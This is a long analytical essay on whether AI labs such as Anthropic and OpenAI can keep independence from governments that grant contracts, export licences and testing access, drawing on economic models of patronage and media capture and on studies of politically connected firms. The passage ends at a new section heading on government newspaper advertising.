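# AI Lab Independence and Political Patronage in Government Partnerships

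## Independence, partnership and patronage: what the terms mean

AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, are the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Governments buy these models, test them before launch and decide which foreigners may use them. They may also come to own shares in the labs. A state-lab partnership is any continuing tie in which a government gives a lab money, access, permission or protection, or receives models or information from it. Through these partnerships, officials hope to get capable software and early warning of dangers, and labs hope to get customers, electricity and legal certainty. But officials can usually withhold what they have the power to grant, so a lab with a lot to lose may start to watch what it says.

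For example, a lab sells a defence agency a model for summarising intelligence reports, and its researchers discover that the model invents details when two reports conflict. The head of the agency has just told legislators that the system is reliable, the contract is up for renewal, and the same government will soon decide whether the lab may sell its next model abroad. The lab can publish the finding, tell the agency in private, or wait until after the renewal. It has good reason to tell the agency first, since an enemy could exploit the fault. But if it then never publishes, an outsider cannot tell whether it kept quiet for security reasons or because it feared losing the contract or permission to sell abroad.

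### Three capacities

Lab independence is a lab's practical ability to publish safety findings, refuse uses of its models and criticise policy without political punishment. Legal rights alone do not secure this ability. An American company has the right to criticise the president, but its executives are unlikely to use it if they expect the company to lose a licence as a result.

A lab may keep one of these capacities and lose another, because different things restrict them. A nondisclosure clause in a testing agreement can stop a lab from publishing what the testers found but leave it free to turn customers away. A lab's ability to refuse depends on usage restrictions, the terms in its contracts or policies that forbid certain uses of its models. A government can override them with an any-lawful-use term, which lets it use a model for any purpose the law allows. A lab that signs such a term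 may still publish papers about the model's faults. Whether a lab criticizes government policy depends on what its executives expect officials to do next, so the criticism can stop even if no contract mentions it.

A lab that refuses a government demand and suffers politically for it has shown courage, but not necessarily independence. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, recounts, for example, that in July 2025 the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 it asked Anthropic to allow any lawful military use instead. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then blacklisted the company.

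Retaliation is a penalty that officials impose on a company because of what it said or refused to do, not because of how it performed. A department that dislikes a supplier's terms may take its business elsewhere, as any customer would, and there is a serious argument that elected governments rather than companies should decide how an army uses its tools. But the department goes beyond acting as a customer when it tells its other suppliers to drop the company too. Such a penalty can also have a chilling effect, in which labs that have not been punished stay silent or comply because they fear they could be next.

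### Three tests of patronage

Political scientists have studied patronage mainly as a bargain with voters, who trade their votes for benefits such as a job or a bag of rice. Hicken (2011) reviewed that literature in *Clientelism* and found no agreed definition, but every definition made the benefit conditional on something in return. Trantidis (2025), in a book also titled *Clientelism*, gives businesses a larger place among the clients. These businesses receive contracts, subsidies or favourable rules in exchange for campaign money, endorsements or friendly coverage.

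Applied to AI labs, political patronage is the discretionary award or withdrawal of public benefits in return for political support or silence. An arrangement has to pass three tests to count:

- The benefit is discretionary. An official chooses who gets it, and no published rule settles the matter. Hicken's counter-example is American unemployment benefit, where politicians have very little say over who receives it.
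- The benefit is selective. It reaches one company and misses a competitor in the same position.
- The benefit depends on political support or silence. Had the company spoken differently, the official would have decided differently.

Transparency International packs much the same elements into its working definition of clientelism, though it has citizens in mind and not companies.

The third test matters most, as two cases in Hicken's review show. Governments in Thailand and Singapore both aimed benefits at particular groups for electoral reasons, but only Singapore's made the benefits depend on loyalty. In Thailand, Thaksin Shinawatra won poor rural voters with cheap healthcare and a debt moratorium for farmers. He clearly hoped for votes in return, but people in districts that backed the opposition still got their health cards. In Singapore in the 1980s, the government began to count votes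 by ward, which roughly meant by apartment block, and the ruling party tied housing services to the results. Blocks that had voted for the opposition could expect to come last for repairs.

The term "patronage" fits labs less well than voters for two reasons. The older definitions describe an exchange of support, but a lab may offer only its silence, which is a weaker contribution. Trantidis also requires an agreement between patron and client, and he warns against using the word where nobody has promised anything in return. A lab that guesses what officials want and stays quiet has made no agreement. It seems best to call that a chilling effect and to keep "patronage" for cases in which officials attach the condition, openly or by a hint that both sides understand.

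Hicken suggests some indirect signs of an unspoken condition in vote buying: how narrowly the politician targets the gift, whether voters also happily take gifts from rival parties, and how much effort the politician spends checking up on voters. The last sign applies best to AI. If officials track a lab's public statements while deciding on its licence, that is some ground for suspicion, though not proof, since officials have other reasons to read what labs publish.

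### Practices that resemble patronage

Several familiar dealings between companies and governments look like patronage and fail at least one of the tests.

| Practice | What sets it apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement | Price and performance decide, and the supplier's opinions do not matter | An agency buys the model that scores highest in an open competition |
| Industrial policy | Support goes to an industry, on terms that any qualifying company can meet | A government guarantees loans for every company that builds a data centre |
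| Lobbying | The company argues its case and promises no loyalty | A lab's staff try to talk senators out of a reporting rule |
| Bribery | An official takes a private payment, usually for a single favour | A salesman pays an official to steer one contract |
| Regulatory capture | The industry bends the regulator | A regulator adopts safety tests that the largest labs wrote for themselves |
| Political patronage | Officials trade a public benefit for support or silence | A minister renews a lab's licence once it drops its criticism of a bill |

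Industrial policy becomes more like patronage as its target narrows from an industry to a single company. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) describes a Trump administration that lowers the risk of building data centres, opens foreign markets to American AI infrastructure and buys stakes in key supply-chain firms. The stakes are inherently selective. Support for a national champion, a company that a government favours and protects because it stands for national strength, already meets the tests of discretion and selectivity. Whether it is patronage then depends on what the government would do if the company began to complain.

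Bribery differs from a patron-client relationship mostly in duration. In Hicken's example, a policeman demands money from a driver, and neither expects to meet the other again. A patron and client do expect to meet again, so each makes decisions with future dealings in mind. A lab that deals with the same officials over a contract this year and an export licence the year after is in that position, and a threat can affect its decisions without being stated.

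Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends its regulator's decisions towards its own interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites George Stigler's conclusion that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation and has it designed for its own benefit. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found that the narratives most often used to justify capture in AI were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Trantidis notes that capture may grow out of a patronage bargain, in which a company gives political support in return for a compliant regulator. An AI lab in such a bargain can have great influence over the rules for AI but very little freedom to criticise the people who grant it that influence.

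### The levers

A lever is a benefit or penalty that officials can apply to one named company. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, catalogue dozens of ways in which states and AI companies strengthen or weaken each other. On the state's side, seven kinds of lever matter here:

- Contracts: a government can buy a lab's models or stop buying them, and Whitford (2026), in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight*, described federal contracts as the Trump administration's mechanism of influence over developers.
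- Export licences: officials can forbid a lab to serve foreigners without permission, as the US Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026, by letter and without published criteria, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*.
- Permits for power and data centres: models need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so whoever controls planning and the grid can hurry a lab along or hold it up.
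- Pre-release testing: a government can seek pre-release access, meaning access to a model before its public launch, usually for security testing.
- Relief from regulation: a government can shield a lab from rules, including those of its own states, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.
- Equity: a government can hold an equity stake, that is, shares with or without voting rights, and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated stakes of five per cent in the leading companies.
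- Exclusion: a government can shut a lab out, in the American case through a supply chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which can bar its products from military systems and contractors' defence work.

Some of these give officials far more discretion than others. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* points to a procurement statute that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from contracts for specific national security systems without notice. Testing looks much less coercive. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.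 He added that nothing in that part of the order authorised a mandatory licence for releasing models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department demanded export licences from Anthropic under a separate legal power. Whatever the reasons, a lab deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme has to consider the other powers the government holds over it. Voluntary schemes can also grow. The order already provided for developers and officials to choose the trusted partners together. By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September the White House wanted to review new models from the two labs before British government testers saw them. These events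 are evidence that officials have discretion, but not yet evidence of patronage, which would require a sign that a lab's politics affected how officials used that discretion.

Labs have some bargaining power of their own. Trantidis points out that clients with a lot to offer can bargain hard and even threaten their patrons, and that the balance of power can shift over time. The Pentagon told its contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic at once but gave itself six months to manage the change, which shows that it depended on the lab too.

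### Why evidence is hard to get

A paper that a manager quietly drops leaves no public record, so outsiders can count the findings a lab publishes but not those it withholds. If one lab publishes eight of its ten embarrassing findings and another publishes eight of forty, they look equally frank from outside. An unpublished finding also isn't necessarily a suppressed one, since the result may have been weak, dangerous to release or commercially sensitive. Hicken describes the same difficulty with voters, who behave the same way whether they comply willingly or unwillingly, so an observer cannot tell which from their behaviour alone.

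Official secrecy makes this worse. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of the new process between government and labs remained confidential. The administration finalised its testing framework that month but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register of every programme that deploys frontier AI, in which officials could classify an entry's content but not its existence. Such a register would help with decisions to use a model, but it would probably miss a lab's decision to say nothing about one.

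The other difficulty is selection, because labs that seek partnerships already differed from other labs before any partnership began. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026), OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a stake, while Anthropic and the White House had not discussed one. If OpenAI later criticised the government less than Anthropic did, the stake might be the cause, or OpenAI might already have been friendlier to the government.

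Suppose partnered labs make four critical statements a year and other labs make ten, a gap of six. If the partnered labs would have made five without the partnership, dependence explains one statement of the gap and temperament explains the other five. If they would have made twelve, dependence prevented eight statements, and the gap understates the harm.

Governments also choose their partners, so which of these is nearer the truth depends on whom officials pick. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes the US government as choosing the vendors that will build the AI systems it comes to depend on, and setting their terms. Studies of vote buying disagree on whether parties favour loyal supporters or swing voters, and Hicken concludes that they do both. Partnership will seem to silence labs more than it does if officials reward friendly ones, and less if they court critics. The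 direction of the error is therefore unknown.

Hardly any leading American lab remains without a government testing agreement, so there are also few to serve as a comparison. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* lists agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, and more than 40 completed evaluations.

Different kinds of evidence help overcome different parts of the problem. Theory predicts which silences to look for. Statistical studies of older industries cover enough organisations to compare similar ones, and case histories trace the steps from a threat to a decision. Contracts show what officials could do, court records sometimes show why they did it, and labs' public conduct shows what changed afterwards.

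## Theory: how dependence on a government changes what an organisation says

Economists have modelled how politicians get favours from companies and how governments keep bad news out of newspapers. Both models partly apply to AI labs. Neither covers the case where a government punishes one company to keep others quiet, which a simple deterrence calculation covers.

### Who decides and who pays

*Politicians and Firms*, a 1994 paper by the economists Shleifer and Vishny, tries to explain why state-owned companies waste money so openly. Air France had far too many staff, and an Italian state steelmaker paid workers at a plant near Naples that never produced anything. The paper argues that politicians want this waste because the surplus workers support them at elections. The manager hires people the company does not need, and the politician subsidises the company.

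If nobody pays bribes, the two sides' gains are:

- Politician: B(L) − C(T)
- Manager: απ + T − wL

L is the number of unneeded workers, B(L) is what their support is worth to the politician, and w is the wage of each. T is the subsidy, net of whatever flows back to the Treasury, and C(T) is the political harm it does to the politician. C(T) is usually smaller than T, because politicians spend the public's money rather than their own. The company's ordinary profit is π, and α is the share belonging to the manager and private shareholders.

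The result depends on control rights, meaning who decides on L if the two sides fail to agree. In an invented example, a wholly private company has a profit of 100, and a favour would cost it 30 and be worth 20 to the politician. If the manager decides, the politician has to buy the favour. A subsidy of 40 that costs the politician 10 would leave each side 10 better off and taxpayers 40 worse off. If the politician decides, he or she can demand one favour after another without paying, until the whole profit of 100 is gone.

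So without bribes, managers who keep control do fewer favours and get bigger subsidies. Private ownership alone does not protect a company. If politicians hold the control rights, more private ownership makes things worse because there is more private profit to take, and a tightly regulated private company can end up with more surplus workers than a state-owned one. Billon and Gillanders (2015), in *State Ownership and Corruption*, tested a related prediction about bribes and found that a one per cent increase in state ownership went with about $125 less a year in informal payments by the firm. This fits the idea that private owners are more rewarding targets.

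If both sides can bribe each other freely, they reach the same level of favours and subsidies whoever has control, and only the bribe differs. But Shleifer and Vishny doubt that such deals hold, because no court will enforce them and a politician who has taken the money can make the same demand again. A lab that stays silent in exchange for political goodwill has the same problem.

The favour can be something other than jobs. Shleifer and Vishny mention African rulers who kept food cheap to prevent riots, and L, the favour in their model, could just as well stand for silence about a model's faults or the removal of a usage restriction. A lab's control rights are then its rights to decide what it publishes and which uses it permits. A lab that accepts an any-lawful-use term gives the government the right to decide on uses, and one that accepts a nondisclosure clause gives it some of the right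 to decide what is published. Officials who hold those rights can get the favour without offering anything in return. On this model, the terms of a contract are a better guide to a lab's independence than the amount of money in it. For example, a non-voting government stake of five per cent would leave the lab's control rights intact, and in the basic model it would change nothing.

Shleifer and Vishny also consider a "decency" constraint on subsidies, under which politicians cannot openly give public money to a company whose owners are already rich. If bribes are impossible too, a profitable company controlled by its managers does no favours for politicians, because no acceptable subsidy would make up for the cost. The constraint probably restrains officials much less when they offer a highly profitable lab permissions instead of money, because an export licence or a quick planning decision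 does not look like a gift to rich shareholders.

### The price of silencing every outlet

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, asked when a government can keep bad news out of the press without censorship. They call a silenced press "captured"; unlike in regulatory capture, the government does the capturing.

In the basic model, *n* news outlets all have the same proof that the government is bad. An outlet that publishes alone earns *a* from its audience, and if *m* outlets publish, each earns *a/m*. One published story is enough to inform every voter. Re-election is worth *r* to the government, which can offer each outlet a reward for dropping the story. The reward may be cash, or a regulation that helps the owner's other businesses. Laws, prosecutors and concern for reputation make these rewards harder to give, so a reward worth one unit to the outlet costs the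 government *τ* units.

It might seem that the government need only replace the a/n that each outlet would earn if they all published. That is too little. Once the others have accepted, an outlet that refuses has the story to itself and earns the full a. The government therefore has to offer a to every outlet, at a cost of τa each and nτa altogether, and it will do so only if re-election is worth more than that:

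- If n < r/(τa), every outlet takes the reward and the story disappears.
- If n ≥ r/(τa), the government gives up and the outlets publish.

Suppose r is 100, a is 10 and τ is 2 (again, invented numbers). Each outlet costs 20 to silence, so the threshold is five outlets. A government facing four outlets pays 80 and keeps its secret. If there were six, it would have to pay 120 to save 100, so it doesn't try. If τ falls to 1, silencing all six costs only 60, and the government pays.

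Ownership affects τ. Besley and Prat expect state-owned outlets to be easy to reward, along with outlets whose owners have other business with the government. For example, the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's three largest national newspapers until 2003, and it stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports and from subsidies for new cars. By the same reasoning, officials have more ways to reward Google or Microsoft, which sell many other products, than a company that sells mostly AI models. Besley and Prat compare newspaper ownership across 88 countries and find a pattern that fits their model, though they call this evidence crude.

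### Policy criticism and private findings

Any lab, professor or newspaper can criticise an export rule, so buying the silence of every critic would cost a government too much. But often only the lab knows of a finding about its own model, and then the government would have to buy off only that lab.

One version of Besley and Prat's model fits this second case. Outlets spend different amounts on reporting, so only the best of them get a difficult story, and the government has to pay only those outlets. If only one lab holds the finding, then with the invented numbers above, it would cost the government 20 to protect a secret worth 100. The lab's silence would become too expensive only if the lab stood to gain more than 50 from publishing.

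How many people know about a fault depends partly on timing. Once an AI model is on sale, outside researchers can test it, so there is little point in suppressing a fault they could soon find. They usually cannot see what happened in training, how the lab's internal monitoring performed, or what an unreleased model does. Under the theory, politically motivated silence should appear in these areas first. The theory also rests on the assumption that the government knows what the outlets know before it makes an offer. Pre-release access can give officials that knowledge, but then the government's testers also know about the fault and might disclose it themselves.

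The comparison with newspapers fails because a newspaper with a scoop wins readers, while a lab that reveals a fault in its own product may lose customers. The lab then has a reason to keep quiet even if no official cares. It may still publish to earn the trust of customers and staff, or because its managers think it right, but its gain from publishing, a, could easily be small or negative. The government would then get the lab's silence without giving anything in return, and it would be wrong to call that patronage.

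A large n also protects policy criticism less than it does in the model. There, one outlet with proof is enough to inform everybody, but a lab's objection to a rule is an opinion, and legislators may put it down to self-interest if the other labs say nothing. A government might therefore be content to silence most of its critics rather than all of them.

Labs also face a free-rider problem. Suppose five labs would each gain 30 if officials dropped a bad rule, but a lab that complains alone expects to lose 40. The labs would gain 150 in total, yet none has reason to complain alone, and adding a sixth lab doesn't change that. If all five sign a joint letter and officials are willing to punish only one of them, each expects to lose 8, so signing is worthwhile.

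Two more of Besley and Prat's extensions apply to AI labs. In the first, new outlets can enter the market at a cost, and the higher that cost, the easier it is for the government to silence the industry. Entry into frontier AI is extremely expensive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. In the second, the government rewards outlets with interviews, which cost it nothing. This works if an outlet values an interview more than breaking the story, even when every rival gets an interview too. A government could reward labs in the same way with private briefings on security threats, though these too would lose value as more labs received them.

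### When a threat is enough

A lab that fears punishment for speaking has to weigh the likely damage against what it would gain. Let p be the amount by which speaking raises the probability of punishment, D the damage from punishment, and V the value of speaking to the lab, including its reputation and its managers' convictions. The lab stays silent when p × D > V.

Suppose a statement is worth $50 million to a lab. If making it adds a 10 per cent risk of losing a $200 million contract, the expected loss is $20 million, and the lab speaks. But the lab keeps quiet if the statement adds only a 2 per cent risk of losing a licence worth $5 billion, because the expected loss is then $100 million. These figures are invented, but actual contracts are also small compared with what else a lab could lose if it displeased the government.

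In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. Nolan reported that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. The full $200 million is about 1.2 per cent of that quarter's revenue, or slightly more than one day's sales.

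Even 1.2 per cent is too high, because it compares the value of a whole contract with a single quarter's revenue. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) described the awards as two-year contracts. Spread evenly over two years, $200 million is $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15 per cent of the quarter's revenue. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the Pentagon would also have to exercise all its options to reach the full amount.

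The contract mattered more when Anthropic won it. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so the contract's ceiling equalled about 14 per cent of that quarter's sales. Anthropic has since grown so fast that losing the contract would do it much less harm. But the 1.2 per cent figure does not measure Anthropic's whole dependence on the state, because the company may have other government income and the contract may attract customers who take Pentagon business as a recommendation.

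Licences give a government more leverage because they affect customers who have no dealings with it. Montti (2026) reported in *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model in June 2026 because of an export control directive. Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. If a suspended model brought in a fifth of a company's sales, and the company sold as much as Anthropic did in the third quarter, it would lose about $37 million a day, and its total loss would exceed the Pentagon ceiling on the sixth day.

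A supplier blacklisted by the government can also lose business from other companies. Contractors may drop it to protect their own defence work, even from projects that have nothing to do with defence. Anthropic has said it could lose billions of dollars from government retaliation, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*, though a company suing for relief has reason to give a high figure.

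Officials may also give up less when they use these levers. A department loses the software if it cancels a contract, but it can refuse an export licence and keep using the model.

In Besley and Prat's model, a government that buys silence has to pay every outlet, so silence becomes more expensive as the number of outlets grows. A threat burdens the government only when officials have to carry it out. If they punish one lab and four others raise their estimate of p, one punishment has silenced five labs. Having many labs therefore protects criticism less well against threats than against bribes.

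David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that after the June order OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, for fear of losing billions to a similar order. His forecast was about releases, not criticism, but the same fear would discourage criticism if labs came to believe that criticism made such an order more likely.

Anthropic has published something close to this calculation. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company's October 2026 share prospectus warned investors that its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. The company also said it expected to keep speaking about AI policy. If it meant both, then V is larger than p × D for at least some of its statements. This is decent evidence against a complete chilling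 effect, but weaker evidence about any particular criticism, because a company can keep speaking in general while dropping the few statements that would anger officials most. Companies also list remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how large Anthropic thinks p is.

### When the state needs the lab

A government may also depend on its suppliers and find it hard to drop them. If only a few companies can supply a capability that an army or a tax office has come to rely on, officials may hesitate to punish them, and those companies may speak more freely than a company that sells the government nothing.

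Shleifer and Vishny assume that each side of a bargain gets what it would have had without an agreement, plus half of what the agreement adds. Suppose that a partnership is worth 100 in total, and that without it the lab would make 40 from other customers and the state would get 10 from older software. The agreement adds 50, so the lab ends up with 65 and the state with 35. If a rival lab offers a good substitute, so that the state could get 50 without the first lab, the agreement adds only 10. The first lab's share then drops to 45 because it has become easier to replace.

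Singh and Reuel describe several sources of such strength. A company can threaten to move to a country with weaker rules. It can keep its models' design secret, which leaves regulators dependent on what it chooses to tell them. Singh and Reuel also think that a country's economic dependence on the technology industry, which contributed 17.7 per cent of Singapore's GDP in 2024, could deter strict oversight. The threat to move seems the weakest of these for a frontier lab, which would find it hard to take hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing commitments abroad.

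The state's dependence lowers p in the deterrence calculation. Losing a licence would do the organisation just as much damage, but officials are less likely to take it away if their own work would suffer. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives this only limited support, because dependence led the Pentagon to allow itself six months to drop the company but did not prevent the blacklisting.

A lab could be indispensable to government analysts and still have no protection from an official who wants to punish it. One reason may be that the state is made up of people with different interests. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a politician bears only part of the cost of a subsidy because the money is public. Punishment can work in the same way. The official who orders it gets the political credit, while analysts elsewhere in government lose their software.

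Governments can also reduce their dependence on any one lab. The Pentagon gave itself alternatives by spreading its awards over four labs, whether or not that was the purpose. In the longer run, the government could seek control. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that politicians always prefer to hold control rights themselves, and they point out that railways, telephones, banking and oil are always publicly owned or at least publicly regulated. If that holds for AI, a lab that becomes indispensable may speak freely for a few years and then face government demands for a say in how it is run.

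A lab with bargaining power might not use it to speak openly. It could instead agree to withhold a critical paper in exchange for a higher price, lighter rules or a faster permit. The argument that a supplier will speak out therefore requires both that the lab has bargaining power and that its managers care about speaking openly.

### How to tell the models apart

Each account leads one to expect something different from labs, and some of it is observable.

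| Account | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over favours | Labs that can still refuse get a new benefit when they give way, and labs that have signed away control give way for nothing | Labs concede equally often and on equal terms, whoever holds the control rights |
| Paying for silence | Labs disclose faults that outsiders could find, and leave out politically awkward ones that only they can see | Labs disclose both kinds equally |
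| Deterrence | After officials punish one lab, others go quiet, above all those with the most to lose from a licence or blacklisting | The others criticise as much as before |
| Labs' bargaining power | The labs that are hardest to replace criticise most, and become quieter when a rival can do the same work | The labs that are hardest to replace are the most careful |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A lab might criticise export policy because officials need the lab, and also withhold a finding about its own model because nobody else could reveal it. The timing of a lab's silence helps to distinguish a bargain from deterrence. If a lab drops its criticism and wins a contract the same month, a bargain is more likely. If it drops its criticism the week after a rival loses a licence, and gets nothing in return, it was more likely deterred.

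Commercial caution is harder to rule out, because it would also lead a lab to hide faults that only the lab can see. A fair test would compare two kinds of findings that hurt sales equally, where only one kind also embarrasses the government. If labs withhold both at the same rate, politics probably has little effect on what they withhold.

Counting published scandals would not settle the matter either. Besley and Prat show that a country may have no scandals because its press is so independent that politicians are afraid to misbehave, or because its press is very obedient. A year in which no lab embarrassed the government could be explained in the same two ways.

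## Statistical studies of firms, newspapers and researchers

Governments deal with thousands of contractors, importers and newspapers, so economists can compare those with political connections to similar ones without them. Their studies give good evidence that officials sometimes favour friends and penalise opponents, and that newspapers on good terms with a government report less about its corruption. But the studies are a poor guide to how large either effect would be among half a dozen AI labs.

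Selection is as much of a problem in studying these organisations as in studying labs, because a company with a former minister on its board may also be bigger or better at the work. Researchers therefore look for an event that changed a company's political position and little else, such as an election result, a sudden death or a quarrel. Economists call this an identification strategy, and how far to trust a result depends mostly on how good the strategy is.

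### Contracts and exemptions for friends

Republicans took control of both the House and the Senate in the 1994 congressional elections. *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) compared listed American companies whose directors had ties to one party or the other. After the election, government contracts increased substantially for companies with Republican ties and decreased substantially for those with Democratic ties.

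The companies did not cause the change in Congress, which makes the result more credible. But a new Congress also changes what the government buys. If Republicans spend more on weapons, and arms makers happen to have more Republican directors, contracts will shift towards companies with Republican directors even without favouritism. Goldman and colleagues controlled for industry and several other company characteristics. This removes much of the problem, but two companies in the same industry can still sell quite different things.

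Officials can also favour a company after signing its contract. In *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts*, Brogaard, Denes and colleagues (2021) tracked contract terms before and after the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians. Politically connected companies bid low and later renegotiated the price, deadline and incentives. The low bid makes the award look fair, according to Boston College's *Getting Around the Lowest-Bidder Rule?* (2020). Sudden deaths are nearly ideal for testing the effect of political connections because they have nothing to do with the contractor. Resignations are weaker evidence, since a scandal that ends a politician's career may also make officials wary of the politician's friends.

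An auditor who checked only whether the lowest bidder won would miss favours of this kind. The options in the Pentagon's AI contracts also make such favours possible.

Connections can also help a company honestly. *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, a study of public purchasing around the world, found that defence companies won contracts worth around 40 per cent more if their managers included former military personnel from the country awarding the contract. These managers may have called in favours, or they may have known what the army needed.

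Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, found a way to distinguish political favours from useful knowledge. In 2018 the first Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese imports, and it let companies apply to the Office of the US Trade Representative for exemptions, product by product. Fotak and colleagues analysed 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies, of which officials approved 14.6 per cent. The researchers then looked at donations in the 2016 election cycle from each company's political action committee, the fund through which an American company supports candidates. Because nobody yet expected the tariffs, no company could have made these donations to escape them.

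Companies that donated more to Republicans were more likely to have their applications approved, while those that donated more to Democrats were less likely. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ) in Republican donations was associated with a 3.94 percentage point higher chance of approval, and an increase of one standard deviation in Democratic donations with a 3.40 point lower chance. An average application's chance would therefore go from 14.6 per cent to about 18.5 per cent with the additional Republican donations, or to about 11.2 per cent with the additional Democratic donations.

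The penalty for Democratic donors is the most telling result. If Republican donors did better only because they had more opportunities to explain their case, giving to Democrats should have made no difference, since it is hard to see how a donation could make a sound application less convincing. The donation results held when the researchers compared companies within the same state, excluded the industries that give most to Republicans, and controlled for the number of employees. Lobbying seemed to help in the main comparison, but its effect was no longer statistically significant within states.

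The researchers found no link between political spending and approval in 14,671 applications to the same administration's separate exemption scheme for steel and aluminium. The Commerce Department ran this scheme, the public could comment on applications, and an inspector general oversaw the process. The result is encouraging evidence for oversight, but officials approved almost 89 per cent of these applications, which left them less scope to reward anyone. The two schemes also covered different goods and countries, so the comparison cannot show that the inspector general's oversight explains the different results.

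Fotak and colleagues' findings on China's strategic industries conflict with their own table of averages. They report that products on a list of these industries were 67 percentage points less likely to get an exemption, and that officials virtually never approved them. They conclude that this criterion, one of several the scheme had published, mattered more than anything else. But in the table, these products made up 62 per cent of the approved applications and 35 per cent of the rejected ones, which implies an approval rate of about 23 per cent, against 9 per cent for all other products. The estimates for donations barely change when the researchers leave this criterion out, so the conflict probably does not affect those estimates. It does weaken the claim that officials mostly followed their own rules.

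The overall distortion was also fairly modest. The researchers estimate that officials would have approved 928 applications without any political spending, rather than 1,022, although this net difference leaves out applications that they rejected for political reasons. An exemption was also an imprecise reward, because it covered every importer of the same product, including competitors of the favoured firm. Officials can target a contract or an export licence much more precisely, at a single lab. A Cato Institute research brief based on the paper cautions that the findings concern a single administration. They do not measure Trump's second term, in which officials have used other means to influence AI labs.

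### Weaker safety checks

Political friends may benefit from lenient regulation, which is less visible than a contract. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) studied workplace deaths in publicly traded Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals and construction. Their data for 2008 to 2013 contain 1,475 annual company records and 1,332 deaths. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a provincial or central government post of at least that rank.

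Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at unconnected companies. That comparison could mislead, because connected companies were larger and more common in construction and coal mining, which are dangerous. But within the same company, the death rate was still more than twice as high in years with a connected executive as in years without one.

Fisman and Wang think the companies used their connections to avoid the cost of complying with safety rules. In years without deaths, they found no public report of a major safety violation at any connected company, compared with a rate of 4.6 per cent among similar unconnected companies. In years with deaths, the rate was about 16 per cent for both groups. Connections seem to have kept inspectors away only until somebody died. But a gap as large as the one in years without deaths could arise by chance about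 one time in nine. The researchers also had to take their data on violations from newspapers, and a well-connected company may be able to keep its name out of them.

The main weakness of Fisman and Wang's study is that companies choose their executives. A company planning a dangerous project might hire a former mayor to deal with the consequences, so the danger would explain the connection rather than result from it. Fisman and Wang reply that in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident, the share prices of connected companies fell over 8 percentage points more than those of other companies. Investors would hardly have reacted so badly if the company had hired the executive to protect it after such an accident. The connected companies were also more profitable than the others, which counts against the explanation that former politicians are simply bad managers. Fisman and Wang still warn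 against reading their results as proof of causation.

They also found a possible remedy. Several provinces passed "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made officials' careers depend on meeting safety targets. In provinces that adopted these rules during the study, the death rate afterwards was 86 per cent lower at connected companies and 30 per cent lower at the others. This suggests that officials will enforce safety at companies they have ties to when their own careers are at risk. However, provinces did not adopt the rules at random, and officials whose promotion depends on a low death count also have a reason to hide deaths. The researchers checked their main result against accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to conceal, and found the same pattern.

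This study points to a danger for AI that could arise even if labs published everything they found. If government testers go easy on a friendly lab, they may never discover some of its faults, and the lab may have less reason to look for them.

### Newspapers that take government advertising

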